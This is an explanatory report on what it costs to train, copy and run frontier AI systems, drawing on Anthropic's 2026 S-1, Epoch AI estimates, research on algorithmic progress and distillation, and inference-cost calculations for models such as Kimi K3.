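On these figures, a company's total spending on research computing is four to ten times its spending on final runs. For the example run, that would mean $500 million to $1.3 billion. This may be too much to charge to a single model, because some experiments benefit only later models. Final runs also probably account for a larger share of the computing operations than of the spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

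The compute used in a model's final training run can be a misleading guide to the cost of developing it. OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, but Epoch AI thinks it probably took more once experiments are included. OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose over the same period, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

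Part of the reason is post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or problem-solver. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. The model has to write each attempt one token at a time, which leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units idle. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of only 5% to 20% for this stage.

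Post-training can therefore cost much more than its share of the operations suggests. If it added 10% to the example's FLOP at 10% utilisation, it would take another 25 million chip-hours, or $50 million. That is 40% on top of the original bill for a tenth more computation. (For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that this stage added between 1% and 30% to the compute of the underlying model.)

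Data and staff add to the total. Text from the public web costs little to collect, but companies also pay for licences and for specialists who write and mark difficult exercises. A hundred thousand exercises at $100 each, for example, would cost $10 million. Staff cost much more. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $1.711 billion on personnel in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). That is more than thirteen times the cost of the example run, though it covers all staff, including those who have nothing to do with training, and $1.1 billion of it was in shares.

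### What a frontier developer spends

The best public accounts of a frontier developer are in Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with the American financial regulator before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic published the S-1 in October 2026 and amended it a week later.

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of this went on research and development, and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Anthropic therefore spent more than $4.4 billion on computing for research and development in those six months, at least 35 times the price of the example run.

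Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter alone, nearly six times what it spent on staff. It had spent $433 million on compute in the whole of 2023, according to Josh You. His *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

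A business can bear costs like these if customers pay for the results. Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 and an operating loss of $693 million. Its reported net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of this came from revaluing financial instruments, not from running the company. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. That would cover its compute for more than three years at the third-quarter rate with no revenue.

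OpenAI has depended more on its investors. Its costs in 2025 were $34 billion against revenue of $13.07 billion, according to leaked accounts discussed in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

Anthropic has also committed to spend more than $895 billion, mostly on infrastructure, with about $448 billion due before the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The amount due by then averages more than $100 billion a year, while revenue in the third quarter was running at $68 billion a year. Most of that revenue depends on how much customers use the models, and Anthropic warns investors that many customers have no long-term contract. If demand stopped growing, the company could struggle to meet these commitments.

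Lenders and suppliers have so far accepted that risk. Several banks and investment firms are funding a company that will buy chips from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic, and Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on the $63 billion deal if Anthropic defaults. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) argues from Anthropic's case that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. The evidence from 2026 supports this, but it comes from a period of very fast growth, when lenders are most willing to lend.

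The supply of computing appears to be a tighter limit. About $5 billion of Anthropic's $9.9 billion third-quarter bill went on short-term contracts, which the company says cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year agreements. It had the money but paid a premium to get enough chips in time. Three of its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also develop their own AI, and Anthropic has warned that they could put their own needs first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

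### Chips, memory and power

The raw materials are not scarce. The processor in an H100 is a piece of silicon with an area of about 8 square centimetres, so the 26,000 in the example have a total area of 21 square metres. At the usual thickness, they weigh less than 40 kilograms in total.

The scarce resource is the capacity to turn silicon into advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most leading AI processors, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A new chip factory takes years to build and equip, so a sudden rise in demand at first mostly raises prices.

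Manufacturers have still increased output quickly. Nvidia's revenue has grown several times over since 2022, and most of it now comes from data centres. The chips in the example would cost about $780 million at $30,000 each, a commonly reported price for an H100. That is just over 1% of the value of Anthropic's $63 billion deal for Broadcom chips, so the chips for a single run of this size are a small order. Chips are scarce because several companies want to do many such runs while also serving customers.

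Memory has become scarce as well. An AI processor needs very fast memory beside it, or it sits idle while it waits for data. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of this memory, so the example's chips together have as much as 260,000 phones with 8 gigabytes each. Making fast memory takes roughly three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as making ordinary memory.

Orders for AI have taken up enough of the manufacturers' capacity to make memory more expensive for phones and personal computers as well, and people buying phones bear part of the cost. The shortage has made building more expensive for AI developers but has not stopped them, because they are outbidding the makers of consumer goods.

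The difficulty with electricity is getting enough of it in one place when it is needed. The example run needs about 36 megawatts for 100 days, which many existing industrial sites could supply. The largest companies are planning for hundreds of times more. Anthropic signed agreements for at least 14.8 gigawatts of capacity between October 2025 and September 2026, and OpenAI plans to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to 龙's article *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. OpenAI's target is about 2.5% of US generating capacity. These data centres would serve customers as well as train models.

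According to the same article, companies that have signed agreements can still struggle to get sites, grid connections, permits and parts, and can face opposition from local governments. Some agreements are also easy to end. Either side can cancel Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX with 90 days' notice, for example. A developer can sometimes avoid the wait for a grid connection by burning gas on site to generate power, as Elon Musk's xAI did in Memphis in 2024.

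The buildings cost less than the chips. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, built its first two Colossus II clusters for $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. That figure can hardly include the processors, because a megawatt supports about 700 H100s, which would cost $21 million. At the benchmark of roughly $11 million per megawatt, housing the example's 26,000 chips would cost $400 million. With the chips, the owner would pay about $1.2 billion before the first run began. The developer can rent the same equipment for $125 million only because the owner expects to use it for many other jobs.

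### Who can afford it

All these figures are for systems like those of 2025 and 2026, and a system that fully met the definition of human-level AI might need a larger training run. The table below scales up the example with the same chips, price and 100-day duration.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Chips | Power | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^25 | 26,000 | 36 megawatts | $125 million |
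| 9 × 10^26 | 260,000 | 360 megawatts | $1.25 billion |
| 9 × 10^27 | 2.6 million | 3.6 gigawatts | $12.5 billion |
| 9 × 10^28 | 26 million | 36 gigawatts | $125 billion |

The leading companies can easily afford the second row. The third is close to 10^28 FLOP, Ajeya Cotra's middle estimate for a system that needs about one human lifetime of learning. It would need about a quarter of the power Anthropic has contracted for, and its final run would cost a little more than Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. If the final run again used about a tenth of all the research computing, the whole programme would cost $125 billion. That would be a very large commitment for any company, but the biggest are already planning on that scale.

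The fourth row is probably out of reach without cheaper computing. Its final training run would need more power than OpenAI hopes to have in 2030. Including experiments in the same proportion, it would cost $1.25 trillion, more than the nearly $1 trillion that Epoch AI estimates the whole industry now invests in a year. Epoch AI says a faster build-out would require dramatic economic changes. Cotra's middle estimates for a brain-sized network start at 10^32 FLOP, a thousand times the compute in this row.

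Developers cannot keep raising their spending at the present rate for long. Anthropic's compute costs were running at about $40 billion a year in late 2026. If they kept quadrupling each year, they would reach $640 billion in two years and $2.6 trillion in three. Spending will have to grow more slowly well before then, so very large increases in training compute would have to come mainly from better chips and training methods.

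Building a frontier system from scratch is currently practical for a handful of companies. Epoch AI counted five at the frontier of AI computing in late 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI arm of SpaceX. Many governments could also afford it, since at least a dozen spend more than $40 billion a year on their armed forces. But they would also need chips, memory, power and experienced researchers, and most countries have to buy the chips from abroad. The United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China since 2022, which is why Nvidia made the slower version of the H100 that MiniMax and Z.ai used.

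These two companies show that following the frontier costs much less than leading it. Each spent around $200 million or less in a year on research computing, a few per cent of OpenAI's total. A follower can read published papers, study the leaders' models or train on their outputs. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. MiniMax also spent a larger share of its budget on final runs, as one would expect if it needed fewer experiments. Z.ai did not, and Denain and Wu warn that three companies are too few to settle the matter. Either way, followers spend less partly because others have already paid to find out what works.

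For nearly everyone else, training a frontier system is still impractical. A university or start-up with $1 million to spend could rent half a million chip-hours, enough for about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. That is less than a hundredth of the compute used in the example run, though about twice what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020.

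## How the cost of reaching a given capability falls

The first AI system to reach a given ability is usually the most expensive. Its developer pays for failed experiments as well as successful ones, and trains the system before anyone has had time to improve the training methods. Later developers can reach the same ability for less money, because better methods need fewer operations and newer chips do more operations per dollar. They can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

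### Effective compute

Researchers measure an improvement in the training recipe by asking how much compute the old recipe would have needed for the same result. If the old recipe takes 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain test score and the new one takes 2 × 10^24, the gain is five. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses this gain to define effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × recipe gain

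A run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP with the new recipe therefore has an effective compute of 10^25 FLOP. Cheaper hardware multiplies the saving, because the developer needs fewer operations and also pays less for each one:

cost = effective compute needed ÷ (recipe gain × FLOP per dollar)

Suppose that recipes become three times as efficient each year and that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation, which is roughly what both have done in the past. The cost of reaching a fixed ability then falls 3.9-fold a year. For the $125 million training run in the previous section, this gives:

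| Years later | Recipe gain | Computation per dollar | FLOP needed | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 × 10^25 | $125 million |
| 1 | 3 | 1.3 | 3 × 10^25 | $32 million |
| 2 | 9 | 1.7 | 1 × 10^25 | $8.2 million |
| 3 | 27 | 2.2 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $2.1 million |

Better recipes do most of the work. With better chips alone, the run would still cost $57 million after three years.

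### How fast recipes improve

The best-known measurement is in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They collected data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation that relates a model's performance to its size, its training data and its date. In this equation, a better recipe has the same effect as adding weights and data. Their central estimate was that developers needed half as much compute for the same performance every 8.4 months, though the data were compatible with anything from 4.5 to 14.3 (the 95% confidence interval). At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.7 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

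The equation assumes that all developers had equally good recipes at any given time, which is false. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho has since called this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The study also covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it misses recent gains from reinforcement learning.

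Newer estimates are mostly higher. One common method is to pick a level of ability and fit a trend line through the models that reached it with record-low compute. Using this method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that the compute needed falls between 2-fold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, but warns that the method is quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025, including the later stages of training.

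This method can easily mislead. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Three months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a version of its R1 model that had almost the same overall score and took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. This eightfold drop is more likely due to the two companies having had different training methods and aims all along than to rapid progress. As a trend, it would mean a 4,000-fold improvement each year.

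Comparing models from one developer avoids some of this trouble. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This implies that training efficiency improved two to five times a year. Ho's own best guess in early 2026 was ten times a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and fifty. He added that his answer might change from day to day.

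*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) notes that existing estimates of how fast recipes improve still differ by an order of magnitude. After three years, the example run would cost $7.1 million if recipes improve twofold a year, but $57,000 if they improve tenfold a year.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some of the measured progress may be out of reach for anyone with a small budget. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models with one modern component removed at a time and measured how much extra compute each needed to reach the same error. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Even after including inventions they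 had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

They then compared two architectures at several scales. The LSTM is the older one and reads text one token at a time. The Transformer dates from 2017 and underlies nearly all current language models. It was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy error target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one, which took more compute.

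The recipe gain grows with scale when error falls faster with compute under the new recipe than under the old one. Suppose the avoidable part of the error falls as C^-a under the old recipe and C^-b under the new one, where C is training compute. The recipe gain grows in proportion to C^(1 − a/b). If a and b are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If a is 80% of b, the gain grows as C^0.2, so using 100,000 times as much compute makes the gain ten times larger.

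Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to about 10^23 FLOP, roughly where the trend for notable models stood in 2023, and could account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain. (The largest runs that year used far more compute.) The move from LSTMs to early Transformers contributed a factor of 352. Another factor of 3.7 came from the discovery that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little data. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total.

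A rate of progress measured on the largest models overstates what a small developer gains. It may also overstate how many good ideas researchers are finding, because some of the gain comes from using an old idea at a larger scale. If future inventions also help more at larger scales, training methods will improve more slowly whenever developers stop increasing the size of their training runs.

However, the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusions extrapolate to runs of about 10^23 FLOP, which are 100,000 times larger. Even if the extrapolation is right, 10^23 FLOP is no longer a large run. A university with $1 million can afford several times that, so it already gets most of the Transformer's measured advantage. The finding matters more for inventions that help only at the scale of today's largest runs.

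Better data probably explains much of the remaining progress. At tenfold a year, training would have become almost a million times more efficient in the nearly six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models have fairly similar architectures. Ho thinks most of the improvement came from replacing raw web pages with carefully selected text and text written by other models.

### Distillation

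In its original form, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, distillation meant training a "student" model to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to possible answers. Companies usually sell access only to a model's text, so today's developers mostly train the student to predict that text, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. The process goes roughly like this:

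1. The developer collects questions or tasks in the area where the student needs to improve.
2. The teacher answers them, if possible with its reasoning written out.
3. The developer throws away the poor answers.
4. The student learns to predict the remaining answers one token at a time.
5. The student then practises by reinforcement learning, if the developer can afford it.

This saves compute because the student trains directly on solutions that the teacher may have learned to produce only after many failed attempts. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated these with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples for a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report.

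An early success of distillation was DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer weights, and training it took only 3% of the compute that BERT needed. But distillation requires a model that has already been trained, so anyone starting from nothing would have needed enough compute to train both BERT and DistilBERT.

Some abilities also transfer better than others. DeepSeek used the outputs of R1 to train several smaller models, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores:

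| Model | Active weights | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Mathematics problems (MATH) | Advanced science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

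The smallest student model still solves most of the ordinary mathematics problems, but on the four-choice science questions it scores not far above the 25% expected from random guessing. A developer who wants one narrow skill can therefore save far more compute than one who wants a general system. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut compute several-fold while keeping a broad range of abilities, but doubts that it can cut it tenfold. Human-level AI needs that broad range, so the smaller saving applies to it.

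### The dispute over Chinese models

The savings from distillation became a political question in 2026. According to a Fudan University memo, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers on 23 February of using fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, US authorities accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers this the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap.

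Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that when US officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot of IP theft over the model in July, researchers replied that there was no evidence and pointed to the model's technical innovations.

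The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation helps mainly at the start of post-training, especially when a model enters a new subject. The long programme of reinforcement learning that follows accounts for a growing share of the final performance, so he thinks distillation matters less than it used to. Using the strongest American models as teachers throughout that programme would cost too much, and Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Beren Millidge likewise argues in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) that Chinese progress would not slow much without access to American models.

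Lambert also points out that Anthropic's Fable 5 probably came out too late for its outputs to have been used to train Kimi K3 or Z.ai's GLM-5.2. This is a good argument against blaming Fable 5, but Chinese developers could have trained on the outputs of older American models.

The two sides also disagree about how good the distilled models are. A White House memorandum in April said that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and look comparable only on selected tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, and gave the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample.

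The clearest test of how much distillation helps Chinese labs would be to cut off their access to the models they distill. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that this would set them back temporarily, and that independent developers would be hurt most because large technology companies have plenty of their own data. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) think distillation plausibly has a significant effect on Chinese capabilities (*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*).

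The public evidence supports the view that distillation saves a useful amount of compute, but does not show that it is the main cause of Chinese AI progress. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If distillation cuts the compute needed by only a factor of a few, these companies must also have had good training methods of their own, or learned from published research, to stay as close behind as they did.

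### What users pay for a fixed ability

Most people who use AI systems pay a company for the output rather than train a system themselves, and the price of a given quality of output has fallen even faster than the estimated cost of training. Epoch AI tracked prices on six tests and found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other tests and levels of performance, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The data ran from April 2023 to March 2025, and the fastest falls came in the final year, so they may not last.

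Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that prices fell more slowly, by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They measured the price of completing a whole test, whereas Epoch AI measured the price per token. Newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive to use. The rate also depended heavily on the level of ability. On the science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

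Prices can also fall because profit margins shrink. To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download. Many companies can offer the same model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attributed a roughly threefold fall in price each year to better recipes and software.

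### How far open-weight models lag behind

Open-weight models also show how quickly an expensive ability reaches people who did not pay to develop it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

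Other measurements give longer gaps:

- Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, using its combined index of many tests.
- In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.
- *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret.

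The last comparison suggests that some open-weight developers tune their models to well-known tests, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. Raschka notes that companies may also have stronger unreleased models. Even so, the delay is months, not decades. It will stay that short only if someone keeps training strong models and releasing the weights, which a company can stop doing at any time.

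### Why the frontier gets more expensive

The cost of reaching a given capability falls, but the cost of building the best available system keeps rising because developers combine better training methods and chips with larger budgets to build more capable systems.

The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation each year, spending on these runs must grow about 3.8-fold a year. If better training recipes also triple what a given amount of compute achieves each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Using the best models has also become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running a test on a frontier model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000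 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on a set of visual puzzles.

How practical it is to build human-level AI depends on whether someone has already done it. The first developer to reach human-level ability will be working at the frontier and will pay frontier prices. After that, the cost of reaching the same ability should fall, because human-level ability is a fixed target.

Suppose the first human-level system needs a final training run costing $12.5 billion, which only the richest companies could consider. If recipes improve threefold a year and chips 1.3-fold, training a system with the same ability would cost $125 million a little over three years later. That fall in cost would take nearly five years if recipes improve only twofold a year, and less than two if they improve tenfold. Distillation could shorten the wait if the first developer sells access to its system.

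Training methods and chips also improve before anyone reaches the target capability, so the first developer could spend less by waiting. But a company that expects its rivals to go ahead has little reason to wait, and may pay billions of dollars to get there a year or two earlier.

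## The cost of copying and running a trained system

A developer that has spent billions of dollars training a system can get a second one for almost nothing by copying the file of weights. Each copy also needs a machine to run on, which costs about as much for the thousandth copy as for the first, and someone has to pay for it every hour that the copy works. People who say that AI could "self-replicate" often fail to distinguish the cost of copying the file from the cost of running the copy.

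### Duplicating the file

A model with 10^12 parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A 10-gigabit link carries 1.25 × 10^9 bytes per second, so sending the file takes:

10^12 ÷ (1.25 × 10^9) = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

The largest open-weight models are somewhat bigger. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, but the company trained it to work with most of its weights rounded to four bits, or half a byte. The file is 1.56 terabytes, according to the cloud company Lambda, and would take about 21 minutes to send over the same link. If every computer with the file sent it to one without it in each round, there would be more than a thousand copies after ten rounds, or about three and a half hours.

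Each copy would have everything the original learned in training. People cannot pass on their skills this way, so a company that needs a thousand more engineers has to find or train a thousand people. But only someone who has a system's weights can copy them, and the companies that sell access to closed models do not release theirs.

### The machine that a copy needs

The weights have to be in the fast memory beside the chips, because the chips reread the active ones for nearly every token. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for any one token, but the next token may need different ones, so all of them have to stay in that memory.

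vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a free program for running models, says that Kimi K3 barely fits on a machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. With the older B200, it takes at least sixteen. The eight-chip machine has 2.3 terabytes of fast memory and draws 14.5 kilowatts, according to NVIDIA. That is as much power as 725 human brains. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends linking 64 chips or more, because larger groups run the model more efficiently.

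Such a machine, with eight chips, costs $300,000 to $500,000 to buy, according to the computing marketplace Akash Network, which also gives a median rent of $8.31 per chip-hour in August 2026. At that price, renting all eight chips costs $66 an hour, or about $580,000 for a year of continuous use. Another marketplace, Spheron (2026), was charging $54 an hour for eight chips in November. A big cloud company that owns its chips pays much less, about $2.26 per chip-hour or $18 an hour for the machine, according to *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026) by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI hardware. Electricity is a small part of any of these hourly costs, at just over $1 an hour for the machine if power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

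### Why sharing a machine makes each copy cheaper

In practice, many running copies share one machine and one set of weights. A running copy here means a single stream of work with its own task and text. If each copy needed its own machine, running it would cost even the owner of the chips $18 an hour.

Sharing saves money because a chip can do arithmetic much faster than it can read from memory. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a model that fits on one chip and uses all its weights for every token:

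time per token = the larger of (p × N ÷ B) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)

N is the number of parameters, p is the number of bytes each parameter takes up, B is the number of bytes the chip reads per second, C is the number of operations it does per second, and b is the number of copies it runs at once. The left-hand term is the time the chip takes to read the parameters, and the right-hand term is the time it takes to do the arithmetic.

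An Nvidia H100 reads 3.3 × 10^12 bytes per second and does up to 2 × 10^15 operations per second on one-byte numbers. For a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters, it takes 21 milliseconds to read the weights for each token but 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one copy, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. The chip can use each weight it reads for many copies, and the arithmetic takes no longer than the reading until there are about 300 copies. Up to that point, each copy still gets 47 tokens per second. At $2 per chip-hour, a million tokens cost about $12 with one copy and 4 cents with 300. Adding more copies beyond that slows them all down without lowering the cost per token.

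Real machines do not save as much. Each copy needs memory for its notes on the text it has read and written, and the chip has to read those notes too. A user who installed Kimi K3 on sixteen H200 chips reported on Moonshot AI's page for the model that the weights left room for notes on about 309,000 tokens, enough for three programming sessions of 100,000 tokens each. On short tasks, the same machine's total output rose about ninefold, from 16.8 tokens per second with one request to 146.9 with 54 at once.

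SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* gives figures for more demanding work, based on replays of real coding-agent sessions. The table combines its B300 results with the hourly prices above, assuming the test used one eight-chip machine.

| Speed of each agent | Agents at once | Cost per agent-hour for an owner | Cost per agent-hour at the August rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 tokens per second | 9 | $2.00 | $7.40 |
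| 105 tokens per second | 5 | $3.60 | $13.30 |
| 154 tokens per second | 2 | $9.00 | $33.20 |

Running agents faster costs more because fewer agents share each reading of the weights. Even at the slowest speed in the table, each agent uses about 1.6 kilowatts, as much as 80 human brains. Linking more chips lowers the cost. SemiAnalysis found that the same work cost about a quarter less at 57 tokens per second, and more than a third less at 154, on a larger Nvidia system that connects 72 chips.

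Engineers can also get more tokens out of each reading. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes little longer than writing one token. The large model keeps the predicted tokens up to the first one it rejects. vLLM used this method to raise Kimi K3's speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens per second on sixteen chips. The large model accepted about 4.7 tokens per pass on programming but 2.6 on creative writing, which is harder to predict.

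### How many copies the training hardware can run

A developer that has just finished training a model has thousands of chips that could start running it. A short calculation gives the number of copies, with D for the number of training tokens, T for the training time in seconds and s for the tokens that each copy writes per second:

1. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the hardware does 6ND/T useful operations per second.
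2. Running the model takes only about 2 × N operations per token, because there is no error to pass back.
3. Each copy therefore needs 2Ns operations per second.
4. Dividing the hardware's speed by the needs of one copy gives:

number of copies = (6ND/T) ÷ (2Ns) = 3D/(T × s)

The size of the model cancels out, because a model with twice as many active weights needs twice the hardware to train in the same time and twice the hardware to run. For the example run described earlier, with 3 × 10^13 tokens and 26,000 H100s working for 100 days, the number of copies at 50 tokens per second is:

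3 × (3 × 10^13) ÷ (8.64 × 10^6 × 50) ≈ 208,000

The number is so large because training requires the hardware to process text very quickly. The chips processed 3.5 million tokens per second during training and could write about 10.4 million per second if they only ran the model. Fifty tokens per second is about 37 words per second, many times faster than anyone speaks.

This assumes that the chips do as much useful arithmetic when running the model as when training it, which they rarely do. The example run used 40% of the chips' top speed. Erdil's fuller calculation includes the time that chips spend exchanging results, and it lists efficient set-ups for several models on H100s. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its weights for every token, the set-up works out at about 36% of the same top speed. For DeepSeek-V3, which uses only a small share of its weights per token, it is about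 4%. The number of copies falls in proportion:

| Share of top speed used in running | Copies at 50 tokens per second | Rent per copy-hour at $2 per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 208,000 | $0.25 |
| 20% | 104,000 | $0.50 |
| 10% | 52,000 | $1.00 |
| 4% | 21,000 | $2.50 |
| 1% | 5,200 | $10.00 |

Long agent tasks probably belong near the bottom of the table. With 208,000 copies running, the example's chips would have about 10 gigabytes of memory per copy, and the weights would take up part of that. SemiAnalysis measured nine Kimi K3 agents running on eight B300 chips. At that rate, 26,000 B300s would run about 29,000 agents. The example model has nearly five times as many active weights as Kimi K3, and the example's H100 chips read memory less than half as fast as B300s, so a few thousand agents is a more realistic figure for long tasks.

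Even a few thousand copies would be a large workforce, and they could work day and night. Denain and Wu found that final training runs use only part of a developer's research computing, so a developer also has other chips that could run copies. A company that can afford to train a human-level system can therefore almost certainly afford to run many copies of it, provided each copy does a person's work with an ordinary number of tokens.

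### When the system has to think for longer

Developers have found that a model often does better if it writes out more reasoning before it answers, or makes several attempts and picks the best. This is called inference scaling, and the extra computation has to be repeated for every task. If each copy needs a hundred times as many tokens to do the same work, the same hardware can do the work of only a hundredth as many people. For this reason, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a paper from the AI policy research institute GovAI, predicts that inference scaling will reduce the number of copies a developer can run at once and make the first human-level systems more expensive.

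A developer can to some extent trade training compute for inference compute. According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, cutting training compute by a factor of 10 takes about 10^1.4, or 25, times as much inference compute. A developer that wanted the abilities of the example model but could afford only a tenth of the training run could train on a tenth of the chips. Each task would then take 25 times as much computation, so those chips could run only about 830 copies instead of 208,000. The developer could reach a given ability sooner and with a smaller training budget, but using that ability would be much more expensive. The trade also works better for some tasks than others. MIRI notes that larger models gain more from each extra token on hard, long tasks, and that the best results still take both more training and more inference.

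The philosopher Toby Ord argues that AI progress increasingly depends on spending on inference, the computation used to run a trained system. He compared two graphs of mathematics competition scores that OpenAI published in 2024 for its o1 model. Using 100 times as much inference raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to about 66%, roughly half the gain. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

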